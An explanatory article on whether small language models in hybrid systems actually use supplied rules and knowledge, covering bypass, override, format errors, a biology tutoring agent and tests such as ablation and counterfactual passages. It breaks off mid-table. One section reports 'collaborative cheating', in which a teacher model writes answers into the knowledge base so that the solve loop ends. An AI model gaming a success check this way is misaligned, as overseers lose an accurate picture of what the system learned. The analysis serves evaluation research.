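# Prior Knowledge and Instruction-Following in Small Language Models: Making a Model Depend on Supplied Knowledge

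## What a small model is asked to do in a hybrid system

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the model computes a score z_v for every token v in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Surrounding software picks a token from this distribution, often the most probable one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The starting text is the prompt, which can hold a question, instructions, a document, worked examples, or all of these.

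The scores depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested openly released models with 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters. Here, a small language model is one with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. That figure comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper that defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one user.

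Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to give the correct next token a higher probability. This stage gives the model broad linguistic and factual knowledge, as Farajidizaji and Raina explain in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), but it trains the model only to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore add a second stage, instruction tuning, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Further training like this is generally called fine-tuning, and a builder can do it again later for a single task.

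### Stored and supplied knowledge

Facts enter a model's weights as a by-product of pretraining, because encoding some pharmacology makes it easier to predict the next word of a pharmacology textbook. Stored knowledge, also called parametric or prior knowledge, is whatever a model can produce from its weights alone. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would limit a 3-billion-parameter model to roughly 1.35 gigabytes of memorised information, useful or not.

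A small model still has room for a good deal of knowledge. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model clinical questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. It got 78.8% right without writing out any reasoning first. Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but a model that fits on a laptop clearly holds much of what is in a medical textbook.

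Supplied knowledge is the facts, rules or instructions that a builder puts in the prompt at run time, without changing the model's weights. A hybrid system combines a language model with explicit components that store or apply this knowledge, such as a knowledge base, a rule engine or a fixed controller.

The model's role varies between hybrid systems. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a clinical system in which fixed rules work out the stage of a patient's disease and select one of nine treatment guidelines, and a language model then writes the plan. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) gave the model a smaller role. In their chatbot for University College London Hospital, an 8-billion-parameter model first picks the topic of a doctor's question from a preset list. It then receives the matching guideline as numbered lines and returns only the numbers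 of the relevant lines, so the doctor reads the hospital's own wording.

### Why builders choose small models

One reason to use a small model is that it is cheaper to run. The 2025 position paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model reduces delay, energy use and computation by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with serving one of 70 to 175 billion. A model on the user's own machine works offline and has no price per token, whereas Alkiek and colleagues quote $50 per million output tokens for a leading cloud model in September 2026. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) argues that, for narrow work with software tools, reliability, low delay and low cost matter more than the general intelligence of the largest models.

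Privacy often matters more than price. European law restricts the transfer of health data outside the EU, and American lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. A vendor contract can cover sensitive data, but many organisations lack the legal review, technical staff and per-query budget this requires. Apple gives privacy as a reason for running a 3-billion-parameter model on its customers' devices.

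A local model also doesn't change unless the hospital changes it. Vendors change hosted models between releases and retire old versions within months, so a hospital that relies on one has to revalidate its system repeatedly. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) set out to replace a hosted model with one that would stay fixed, fine-tuning it to read head-scan reports and label any bleeding by its age. On 100 reports checked by radiologists, their model scored 0.845 and GPT-4o scored 0.850 on a measure that averages performance across the labels. They estimate that a single consumer graphics card is enough to train and run the model. It has 12 billion parameters, which puts it just above the cutoff for "small".

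Small models are also easy to fine-tune, which takes a few hours of processor time at this scale. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) fine-tuned eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on emergency cases. A 1-billion-parameter model matched the recorded triage level in 29% of test cases before fine-tuning and 65% after. The gain is real but easy to overrate, because 46% of all the cases were at one level, and a program that always named that level would have comfortably beaten the model before fine-tuning. The best tuned models outscored two commercial models that had not been fine-tuned this way on triage and on choosing a specialist, but remained behind them on diagnosis.

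Diagnosis relies more on medical facts that are not in the patient's notes, which may be why it stayed hard. If so, the obvious remedy is to supply those facts, as a hybrid system does.

### What the explicit part is for

A builder could also put new facts into a model by fine-tuning, but a knowledge base is attractive because people can read it and edit or remove single lines. In the medical system of *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025), updating a guideline means editing a passage of ordinary language in a versioned file. The versions matter because hospitals adopt new guidelines at different times, and someone reviewing an old case needs the version in force at the time. The system can also stack a local protocol on top of a general one.

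Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026), in *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, set two design conditions. Whoever maintains the knowledge base (in their case a larger language model) must be able to predict how adding or removing an item will change the system's behaviour. It must also be possible to correct that behaviour by changing the knowledge base alone. Both conditions assume that the system's answers depend on the knowledge base. If they don't, the knowledge base is still readable, but editing it has no effect on the answers.

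### Bypass, override and format breakdown

In an invented example, a clinic runs an assistant on a small language model. For each question, software finds the relevant clinic rule and puts it in the prompt, with instructions to answer from that rule alone and to reply in two fields, the rule's number and the answer. A nurse asks how many days of antibiotics to give for a simple bladder infection. Suppose the standard textbook answer is three days, but the clinic has chosen five because of resistance in the local bacteria and recorded this as rule 12. The model should reply "12" and "5".

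Suppose the assistant replies "12" and gives "3" as the rule number. The rule was in the prompt and the format is correct, but 12 is the textbook's figure, not the rule's. This error is called override. The supplied knowledge contradicts the model's prior, which is the answer it tends towards before taking the rule or instruction into account, and the output follows the prior. Including the rule number makes the error worse because the wrong figure then appears to come from the rule.

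A model's prior knowledge can override instructions as well as supplied facts. Farajidizaji and Raina told models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, to report the opposite of a review's sentiment, or to double the result of a sum. The smaller models often gave the ordinary correct answer anyway. Anyone who scored them against the ordinary answer key would have marked these failures as correct, and a clinic that tested its assistant against the textbook would make the same mistake.

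A year earlier, rule 12 still gave three days, like the textbook. The assistant would have replied "12" and "3", which was correct then, but it would have given the same number of days with no rule in the prompt. This failure is called bypass, in which the model answers correctly from stored knowledge and the supplied knowledge has no effect. No patient is harmed in this case, but the clinic has lost control over the answer without any sign of it.

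Bypass sometimes leads to override, as when the clinic changes three to five and the assistant carries on with three. But a model that has an answer in its weights can still follow the text when the two conflict. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that name Paris as the capital of France when the document in the prompt is about something else. When the document gave the capital as Tokyo, and the models were instructed to prefer a relevant document to their own knowledge, they answered "Tokyo". Across the facts tested in this way, each model followed the altered document at least 92% of the time.

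Format breakdown occurs when the model's output doesn't follow the required layout. For example, the assistant writes, "Five days, in line with clinic policy, though three is often enough." A nurse could use that answer, but the program that reads the two fields either stops or records nothing. The term also covers skipped steps, as when the instructions require a check of the patient's allergies before any answer and the model goes straight to the number. Hybrid systems normally require strict formats because the model's output usually goes to other software that accepts only one layout. Ive and colleagues restricted their chatbot's model to topic names and line numbers for this reason.

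These failures need different remedies, although people group them together because in each one the model did not use the rule properly. Software that permits only a rule number and a whole number will prevent rambling replies but leave the answer "3" as likely as before. Removing textbook medicine from the weights would reduce bypass and perhaps override, but it would not help a model that cannot keep to two fields. A builder who counts only wrong answers will group override with format breakdown and miss bypass entirely.

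### Why a correct answer does not show its source

Bypass stays hidden because, when the weights and the prompt both support an answer, the model gives the same answer whichever it uses. The models that Afendulev and colleagues tested answered "Paris" after reading that the capital of France is Paris, and also after reading that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that this overlap is common, since retrieval collections often cover the same sources as the training data. Checks that look for a conflict between answer and document find nothing in these cases.

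A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the supplied text if the model could often have answered correctly without it. Suppose a model either uses the text and is always right, or ignores it, answers from its weights, and is right with probability s. Its closed-book accuracy, measured with no supporting text, gives an estimate of s. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model used the text by 1/s. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.788 on the licensing questions, which gives a factor of about 1.27, enough to raise a 50% probability that it used the text to only 56%. As s approaches 1, the factor does too, and a correct answer no longer helps determine whether the model used the text. Real models may well combine the text with what they learned in training, which makes the inference harder still.

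The same formula shows when a correct answer is informative. If rule 12 gives five days and the textbook gives three, the model will seldom produce "5" from its weights alone, so s is close to zero and a correct reply is strong evidence that the model used the rule. Most of a clinic's rules probably agree with the textbook, and a high score on those is very little evidence that the model used them.

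Removing the text and checking whether the answer changes is a better guide, but Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe an ambiguity there too. If the answer stays the same, the passage may have been irrelevant, or it may have been directly relevant but already present in the model's weights.

### The trade-off as a claim

A builder might choose a smaller model so that less stored knowledge interferes with the supplied text, but that model may also be worse at following instructions. Moon and colleagues, who ran into both problems with a prototype agent that solves biology questions and is meant for use in education, call this the "curse of prior knowledge". The claim to be tested is that models with more capacity store more knowledge and so give more answers that don't depend on the supplied text, while models with less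 capacity follow instructions less well and so more often ignore a rule or break the format.

A model's stored knowledge varies by subject. It may know the textbook length of an antibiotic course but have no way of producing the on-call specialist's number, which hospital guidelines also contain. It could therefore answer from stored knowledge instead of the guidelines in the first case but not the second. Stored knowledge and instruction-following also need not improve together. Li argues that facts need a certain number of parameters however good the training, while skills such as instruction-following fit into fewer parameters as methods improve. If that is right, newer models of a given size should follow rules better without storing more facts, and the trade-off should ease with time.

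## A tutoring agent that met both failures

The term "curse of prior knowledge" comes from a small experiment in educational software. In May 2026, Moon, Rosé and Stamper described Cognitive Agent Compilation, a method for building a program that solves problems using a written list of facts and hints that people can read and edit. Their prototype solved 27 biology questions and got stuck on the 28th.

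They wanted an artificial learner whose knowledge has known limits. Educators use simulated students to train new teachers, to try out exam questions and to give real students someone to teach. A simulated pupil who hasn't yet studied photosynthesis should get photosynthesis questions wrong, and language models are bad at this. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the problem the competence paradox, because developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to be partly ignorant. The model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when the prompt tells it to act as a novice. Bypass was a hidden weakness in the clinic's assistant because the answer was still correct, but when a simulated pupil is supposed to get a question wrong, the correct answer is itself the error.

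Older simulated students avoided the paradox because developers wrote all of the students' knowledge as rules, including the faulty procedures behind their mistakes. This took a lot of manual work and did not extend well to open-ended subjects. Cognitive Agent Compilation replaces most of that work with two language models. A large one, the teacher, writes the knowledge, and a small one uses it to solve problems.

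Yuan and colleagues want developers to declare what a simulated learner can access, using a five-level scale that runs from no stated limits to limits calibrated against real students. A finished agent of this kind could claim the second-lowest level, a fixed and stated body of knowledge, only if it answered from that body of knowledge.

### How the agent works

The agent keeps three stores of text. The goal list starts with the question and grows as the agent adds subgoals. Working memory holds what the agent has established so far. The knowledge base holds the teacher's items, which include biology facts and "policy cues", or hints about what to do next in a given situation.

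At each step, software turns the current goal and working memory into a query and looks for the knowledge item most similar to it. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between two embeddings, q and d, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

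The best match goes into the small model's prompt. The model then has three permitted actions: set a subgoal, update working memory, or answer the current goal. Software chooses among them by comparing the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens standing for each action. In the probability formula given earlier, every token has the same denominator, so for two actions a and b

log p(a) − log p(b) = z_a − z_b

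and the action with the highest score wins. A model that follows instructions poorly therefore can't invent a fourth action, though it still has to write a sensible subgoal or memory entry. The scores also let a developer see whether a choice was close. Moon, Rosé and Stamper are careful not to call this an explanation of the agent's behaviour, since the scores themselves come from a network that nobody can read.

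The agent attempts a question, and software checks the result. If the agent has not reached the right answer, the teacher writes new items, software adds them to the knowledge base, and the agent tries again. The teacher was a 27-billion-parameter model. Its weights were compressed to four bits each, or about 13.5 gigabytes in all, so the whole system could run on local hardware. The teacher needed a carefully written prompt to produce items in the right form.

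### One question, step by step

Moon, Rosé and Stamper include the record of one successful run. The question was which of glycogen, cellulose, sucrose and starch counts as dietary fibre. The agent took four steps, paraphrased below.

| Step | Item retrieved | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cue: once working memory has cellulose as an indigestible plant carbohydrate, head for a solution | Set a subgoal: find the option that is an indigestible plant carbohydrate |
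| 1 | Cue: if the goal is to find the source of fibre and working memory has cellulose as indigestible, consolidate and continue | Update working memory: cellulose is an indigestible plant carbohydrate, so it fits |
| 2 | Fact: cellulose is a dietary fibre that humans can't digest | Answer the subgoal: cellulose |
| 3 | Cue: if working memory has cellulose as indigestible, answer the question | Answer the question: cellulose |

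The final probabilities were 0.845 for cellulose, 0.128 for glycogen, 0.022 for sucrose and 0.006 for starch. Cellulose was 6.6 times as probable as glycogen, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 between their scores.

The agent split the problem, recorded that cellulose is indigestible and drew the conclusion, but it recorded the claim at step 1 and received the fact supporting it only at step 2. It could have taken the claim from the cues, which already mentioned it, or from the model's weights. The first cue also applies only once working memory contains the claim, which the agent had not yet recorded. Retrieval selected the cue because its wording resembled the question, regardless of whether its condition held.

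The cues also give a fair idea of which option to choose. Three of the four retrieved items are advice on how to proceed, yet each of them names cellulose, and the first links it to dietary fibre before the agent has done anything.

### Answers in the knowledge base

Sometimes the teacher went further and wrote the final answer into the knowledge base, which Moon, Rosé and Stamper call "collaborative cheating". The teacher doesn't have to intend this for it to happen. The loop ends when the agent gets the question right, whichever item helped it do so, and stating the answer is the quickest way to end the loop.

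Collaborative cheating is almost the opposite of bypass. The agent does depend on the supplied knowledge, so deleting the item would change the answer. But the item contains no biology. An agent with "the answer is cellulose" in its knowledge base has learned nothing that would help it explain why people can't live on grass.

Research on explanations ran into the same pair of problems some years earlier. A common way to judge an explanation of a model's behaviour is to give it to a second model, the simulator, and see whether the simulator can now predict the first model's output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) points out that success means little if the simulator could have guessed from the input alone, or if the explanation just restates the output. To correct for this, the method first checks whether the simulator can predict the output from the explanation without the input.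 It sorts the cases into leaking and non-leaking groups, works out within each group how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy, and averages the two results:

LAS = ½ (gain among leaking cases + gain among non-leaking cases)

Equal weighting stops explanations that leak the answer from dominating the score when there are many of them. The method does not treat leaking as a fault in itself, because good explanations often leak the answer. By its estimate, about 85% of human explanations did so in one dataset and about 97% in another.

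Knowledge items also have this property. The fact that cellulose is a dietary fibre fully answers the cellulose question, and it is also something a biology student should know. A filter that removed every item that reveals the answer would remove such facts as well as the items that are cheating.

Moon, Rosé and Stamper propose a better filter, which checks whether an item is useful beyond the question that prompted it. An item that dictates one answer will not help with similar problems, so software could detect and discard it while the teacher is still building the knowledge base. They give no results for this filter. It would easily catch "the answer is B", but the cues in the cellulose run are harder to classify, since they don't dictate an option but would be useless for any question about, say, enzymes. The filter also needs enough similar problems to test against, because in a set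 of only a few dozen questions, a good fact may be relevant to just one.

*GRASP* (2026) describes a related check, in a system where a language model writes skills for an agent as short documents and software accepts a new skill only after testing it on held-out tasks. Adding this check to rival methods improved all of them on tasks like those they had learned from, but none of them on tasks of a different kind. For a biology tutor, passing such a test would therefore be decent evidence that an item helps with similar biology questions, but little evidence that it helps with other kinds. The system also records which failure prompted each skill and which test score justified keeping it. A similar record would help a teacher decide whether to trust an item.

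Even if a builder prevented bypass by stopping the small model from using its stored biology, the teacher could still leak the answers to it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), explanations barely changed the simulators' predictions when the categories had their ordinary names, apparently because the simulators relied on what they already knew about the task. Anonymising the categories prevented this, and an "explanation" that merely named the predicted category then scored highest, above every real explanation method in the comparison.

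### The 28th problem

The 27 solved problems took a mean of 3.1 iterations each and produced a knowledge base of 188 items, about seven per problem. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy because the loop repeats until it succeeds. A program that picked one of four options at random on every attempt would need four attempts on average. Running the finished agent on new questions would better test what the knowledge base contributes.

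On the 28th problem the agent failed for 150 iterations, and Moon, Rosé and Stamper ended the experiment. Blind guessing would almost never miss 150 times in a row, so the agent was evidently stuck. The cause was retrieval, because although the teacher kept adding items, the similarity search increasingly failed to retrieve the new ones as the knowledge base grew. In several cases it returned items unrelated to the question.

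This differs from the failures described so far because the needed item never reached the prompt. Suppressing the small model's stored knowledge would not have helped and might have made matters worse, since the model would then have depended entirely on retrieval for facts.

Moon, Rosé and Stamper compare the stall to the fan effect in human memory, in which people who have learned several facts about one person or thing tend to be slower and less accurate at recognising any one of them. The usual explanation is that activation spreads from a concept to everything linked with it, and the more links "fan out", the less activation reaches each linked item. Some psychologists have questioned how general the effect is. In the agent, the equivalent would be many items with overlapping wording competing to match the same query.

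Other work on embedding-based memory supports a broad version of the comparison. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports that retrieval became less precise as more memories were stored, and likens this to the fan effect. In a simulation with 1,000 facts spread over 30 days, adding competing memories made older facts harder to retrieve, in a pattern similar to human forgetting curves.

But size alone probably didn't stop the agent, since 188 items is a tiny collection. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount and type of stored material separately. Its agents had to act on a traveller's updated preference while other memories accumulated. Harmless additions had limited effects. Repeated history and entries that conflicted with the update did much more damage, either by keeping the right memory out of the three retrieved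 or by confusing the model even when that memory was retrieved. Embedding-based retrieval was especially likely to miss the right memory when others had related meanings.

The repair loop seems likely to produce that kind of crowding. After each failure the teacher writes more items about the same question, and the cues in the cellulose run are nearly paraphrases of one another. If the teacher did the same on the 28th problem, each new attempt would have added more near-duplicates to compete with the item the agent needed. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what Ding and colleagues found better than the idea that the knowledge base was simply too large.

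Moon, Rosé and Stamper conclude that the agent needs more selective retrieval. Setting a minimum similarity score, below which the agent receives nothing, looks unlikely to solve the problem. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examined a memory system that had no such threshold and always supplied the nearest match, even before it had stored anything relevant. Nearest-match similarities were 0.60 to 0.64 for queries on different topics within a single database-querying task, and 0.56 to 0.63 for queries from entirely different tasks, so no threshold would separate the two groups cleanly.

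### The evidence for the curse

The curse, as Moon, Rosé and Stamper describe it, is that a model that is too large doesn't need the cognitive structure, while in one that is too small, "coherence in following rigid instructions breaks down". They regard this as the central trade-off of their method, not a defect of one prototype, because replacing the model with a fixed controller would make the agent more predictable but narrow the range of problems it could handle.

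Moon, Rosé and Stamper originally planned to find one set of knowledge items that would let six recent instruction-tuned models, all under 1 billion parameters, solve the problems. These models failed to follow the structured instructions in varying ways, so the team switched to a single model of about 2 billion parameters, which could follow the format. This is some evidence that the first six were too small, but the team doesn't report failure rates, and the models differed in more than size. The researchers themselves attribute a model's suitability largely to the kinds of data it saw in pretraining. The results could reflect a size threshold or a lucky choice of model.

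Dropping the other models made gaps in the knowledge base harder to detect, because the one remaining model may fill them from its weights. Testing with several models that lack different facts gives some protection. *Evaluating the Knowledge Dependency of Questions* (Moon, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used language models in place of students to judge whether exam questions tested a given fact. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.74 with results from human participants when all 18 models were used, and 0.65 with four of the smallest. Even a large panel could still miss gaps in the tutoring agent's knowledge base, because models trained on similar text tend to know the same textbook biology.

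Moon, Rosé and Stamper report no measurements to support the claim that larger models bypass the structure. They don't compare model sizes, and they don't give the score of any model, including the one they kept, on the same questions with an empty knowledge base. The claim is still plausible, because the 4-billion-parameter model that did well on medical licensing questions would need little help with questions about dietary fibre. But the 2-billion-parameter model they chose may well know about cellulose too, so it may also bypass the structure.

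The exact size of that model is also unclear. Moon, Rosé and Stamper call it Qwen2.5-2B, but the Qwen2.5 series has no 2-billion-parameter version. They may have rounded the size of the nearest models, which have 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, or written the wrong version number, since the later Qwen3.5 series does include a 2-billion-parameter model. The difference matters because their claim is about size, and the largest candidate is twice as big as the smallest. The candidates also come from different generations, which matters if Li is right that newer models follow instructions better at a given size.

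The mean of 3.1 iterations is weak evidence against widespread bypass. If the model could have answered from its weights, it should have solved most questions at the first attempt, before the teacher added anything. But the average could include many first-attempt successes, and the agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to biology, such as setting a useless subgoal or never choosing to answer. New cues could fix those problems while the facts still came from the weights. In the cellulose run, most of the retrieved items were about procedure.

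A builder who uses the curse to choose a model would look for a mid-sized one, large enough to follow the format but too small to know the answers. The prototype doesn't show that such a size exists. Models may learn school biology at a smaller size than they need to follow the format. If so, every model that can run the agent can also bypass it. For a hospital's telephone list, which no model has seen, any model that can follow the format would work.

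Undetected bypass would also undermine the agent's planned uses, such as knowledge tracing, in which software estimates from a student's answers which pieces of knowledge the student has mastered and then predicts later answers. If the small model supplies some of the required biology from its weights, the knowledge base will list too little for each question. The software will then predict correct answers from students who lack knowledge missing from the list. Moon, Rosé and Stamper suggest checking for this by comparing predicted errors with real ones, and by deleting core items to see whether the agent still answers correctly. They have not yet reported either test.

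## Testing whether an answer depends on the supplied knowledge

Context dependence is the degree to which a model's output changes when the supplied knowledge changes. A builder can test for it in four ways that take little effort, each time asking the same questions again after changing what the prompt supplies. The prompt can supply no knowledge, everything except the relevant item (the deletion that Moon, Rosé and Stamper suggest), an altered version of that item, or text about something else. The tests work best in that order, because the builder learns little from altering an item until they know what the model would have answered without it.

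### The closed-book baseline

In the first run, the model answers the questions without the knowledge base. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, twelve models averaged 73% with the document and 31% without it. *MGAL* reasonably concludes that performance comes largely from the document, but up to 42% of the correct answers (31 out of 73) could have come from the models' weights. Without the document, the models could still give well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria, but they missed details found only in the text.

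The baseline also sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly with no text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, labelled the two groups "known" and "unknown", and found that the known share rose from 1.3% for a model with 360 million parameters to 18.5% for one with 7 billion. A builder who changes the model therefore has to run the baseline again.

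Multiple-choice questions inflate the baseline. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options for the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

and a score of 40% means that it knows only 20% of the answers. Asking for a free answer avoids this, and is usually closer to what the finished system will do.

Even when a model answers freely, a single answer can be a fluke. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) needed a reliable record of what an 8-billion-parameter model had stored so that they could test a method for suppressing it. They asked each question several times without any text and treated the most frequent answer as the stored belief. Repetition helps only if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, since otherwise every answer is the same. They dropped a question if its most frequent answer made up less than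 half of the samples. They then used two other models to judge whether the stored belief contradicted the reference answer and the passage, and counted a conflict only when both judges found one. Out of 5,901 questions in one dataset, this left 1,427 conflicts and 1,546 cases of agreement.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the wording instead. They showed the model two rival answers separately and asked, in several paraphrases, whether each was correct. They kept a question only if the model accepted one answer and rejected the other every time. Requiring a rejection matters because models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests. The filter kept only 177 of about 13,700 questions for one 7-billion-parameter model and 6,217 for another, so the two models' scores come from largely different questions and are hard to compare. Filters like these also select the firmest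 beliefs, so later tests will probably show the model overriding the supplied knowledge more often than it would on a typical set of questions.

### Whether a question needs its fact

A low baseline leaves open whether the supplied fact is enough to answer the question. For exam questions, Moon, Yang and colleagues measure this as knowledge-dependent answerability, the probability that people who get a question wrong will get it right once they see the fact:

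KDA = P(right with the fact | wrong without it)

In one study, 116 people answered multiple-choice science questions twice, first without the relevant facts and then with them. The 480 questions covered 120 facts, with four questions for each. People's results had a correlation of 0.74 with language models' scores when three collections of questions were pooled, but the correlations within the collections were 0.73, 0.16 and 0.17. In the two collections with low correlations, people who had seen the fact got nearly everything right, which left little variation to predict. Models can therefore help find bad questions in a mixed set, but they are much less useful for ranking questions that are all easy once people have seen the fact.

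A high score doesn't rule out guessing, because the formula excludes respondents who answered correctly without the fact. One question asks where coyoteite can be found and offers rocks, scissors, spoons and pens. It scored 0.90 with the models, although someone who had never heard of coyoteite could answer it. A builder should therefore report closed-book accuracy alongside this measure.

A low score can mean a second fact is missing. One question, which scored 0.39, asks what shape quartz crystals are made up of, and the supplied fact describes them as six-sided. The expected answer is "hexagons", so the solver must also know that a hexagon has six sides. In a hybrid system, the model would have to supply that second fact from its weights, or the builder would have to add it to the knowledge base.

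### Removing an item

The deletion test is also called knowledge ablation. If the agent still answers correctly without a core item, the answer may well have come from the model's weights.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the clinic tests its assistant on 100 questions, each covered by one rule.

| Run (invented figures) | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All rules available | 90 |
| No rules at all | 62 |
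| Matching rule removed, other rules kept | 70 |

Assume for simplicity that the 62 questions are all among the 70, and the 70 all among the 90. The assistant's 90% accuracy doesn't show that it follows the clinic's rules, because it still answers 70 of those 90 questions correctly when the rule is removed. It answers 62 of the 70 correctly with no rules at all, which is heavy bypass. For the other eight, a neighbouring rule probably supplied the answer.

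The model can't answer the remaining 38 questions without the rules, but with them it gets 28 (74%) right. This 74% is also the assistant's knowledge-dependent answerability over the whole set. It predicts how the assistant will do when the clinic adds a rule that no textbook contains better than the 90% figure does.

The eight questions also illustrate a weakness of removing items one at a time. If two rules give the same information, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. All four items that the tutoring agent retrieved for the dietary fibre question named cellulose, so deleting one would prove little. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering*, measured how well single removals predict the effect of removing several items together, with about eleven items per question. The correlation between predicted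 and actual effects was 0.24. A formula based only on the number of items removed did better, at 0.39. Removing items in random combinations and averaging each item's effect reached 0.57, but this needs many more runs of the model. More simply, a clinic could delete all its rules on bladder infections and then restore them one by one.

A changed answer can also mislead, because the mere presence of text seems to disturb small models. An answer may change when a builder adds or removes a passage even if the model never used what the passage says. Pandey took questions that models had answered correctly without a passage and gave the models a passage containing the correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter model then got 42% of them wrong, and it got 51% wrong with passages from an ordinary search.

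Those figures probably overstate the disturbance. Pandey chose the first set of passages by searching for the answer's words, and some will contain those words without answering the question. Pandey also instructed the model to answer from the passage, so a model that declined to answer when the passage was unhelpful was following instructions. However, relaxing that instruction made little difference in a smaller trial. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.0% when told to use the passages, 12.5% when told it could rely on its own knowledge, and 19.5% with no passages.

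The best precaution is to change one thing at a time. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how models use records of past conversations, changing only the heading above the supplied messages shifted the measured use of those messages by 10 to 14 percentage points. When the clinic removes rule 12, it should keep the heading and replace the rule with an unrelated one of similar length.

### Altering an item

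Altering a rule, unlike removing it, can distinguish a model that ignores the rule from one that reads it and already has the answer stored. A counterfactual context is a supplied text that supports an answer contradicting what the model has stored.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automatically replaced names, dates and numbers in passages. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and recorded whether its new answer was the original, the substitute or something else.

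Huang and colleagues report the results with three measures. Context recall (ConR) is the share of answers that match the supplied text, and memory recall (MemR) is the share that match the stored belief. The memorization ratio compares them:

MR = MemR / (MemR + ConR)

Suppose the clinic now changes the rules for the 62 questions that its assistant can answer alone. The assistant gives the new answer 22 times, the old answer 34 times and something else 6 times. Context recall is 35% (22/62), memory recall is 55% (34/62), and the memorization ratio is 61% (34/56). The bypass was harmless in the 22 cases, because the assistant follows the rule when the clinic changes it, but in the 34 cases the answer stays the same after the rule changes.

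The memorization ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can improve even when the model gives fewer answers that match the text. A builder therefore needs context recall and memory recall as well. On one set of news questions, a prompt designed to make the 8-billion-parameter model follow the text cut the ratio from 12.0% to 9.3%, but context recall also fell, from 60% to 52%. On another set, with several conflicts in each passage, context recall was 4.5% and memory recall was 13.5%. The resulting ratio of 75% covers only the 18% of answers that matched either source, and the other 82% matched neither.

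A low ratio can also come from questions whose answers the model never knew. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the ratio can't distinguish these from questions where the model knows an answer but sets it aside for the supplied one. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), the ratio also fell as a model received more supporting passages. Ratios from different systems are comparable only if the builder screened the questions the same way and supplied similar amounts of text.

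Careless alterations can also make a passage absurd, and a model may then reject it despite having read it correctly. Human graders found 84% of Longpre and colleagues' ordinary substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guarded the gates of heaven. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by finding cases where the passage was right and the model's stored answer was wrong. Their model's memorization ratio was 19% on one set of these natural conflicts and 59% on a set of invented ones, although the two sets also differ in other ways. For the clinic, changing five days to six is a better test than changing it to five hundred.

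When a language model scores the answers, its own prior knowledge can affect the results. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark free-text answers against a reference. Its agreement with a human marker (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. If the answers are numbers or names, ordinary software can compare them with the reference without using any knowledge of the subject.

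### When the model has already given an answer

Results also depend on whether something in the prompt triggers recall of the stored answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five large models with false statements on 450 questions, such as who directed a given film. The paper used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often the fact appeared in a model's training data.

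In one setting, the prompt contained only the false statement and the question. In another, the model answered the question first, and the next turn presented the false statement as a new source that contradicted its answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false statement, for the least and most popular thirds of the subjects.

| Model | Statement alone: least popular | Statement alone: most popular | After own answer: least popular | After own answer: most popular | Coefficient β |
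|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | −0.391 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | −0.376 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | −0.503 |
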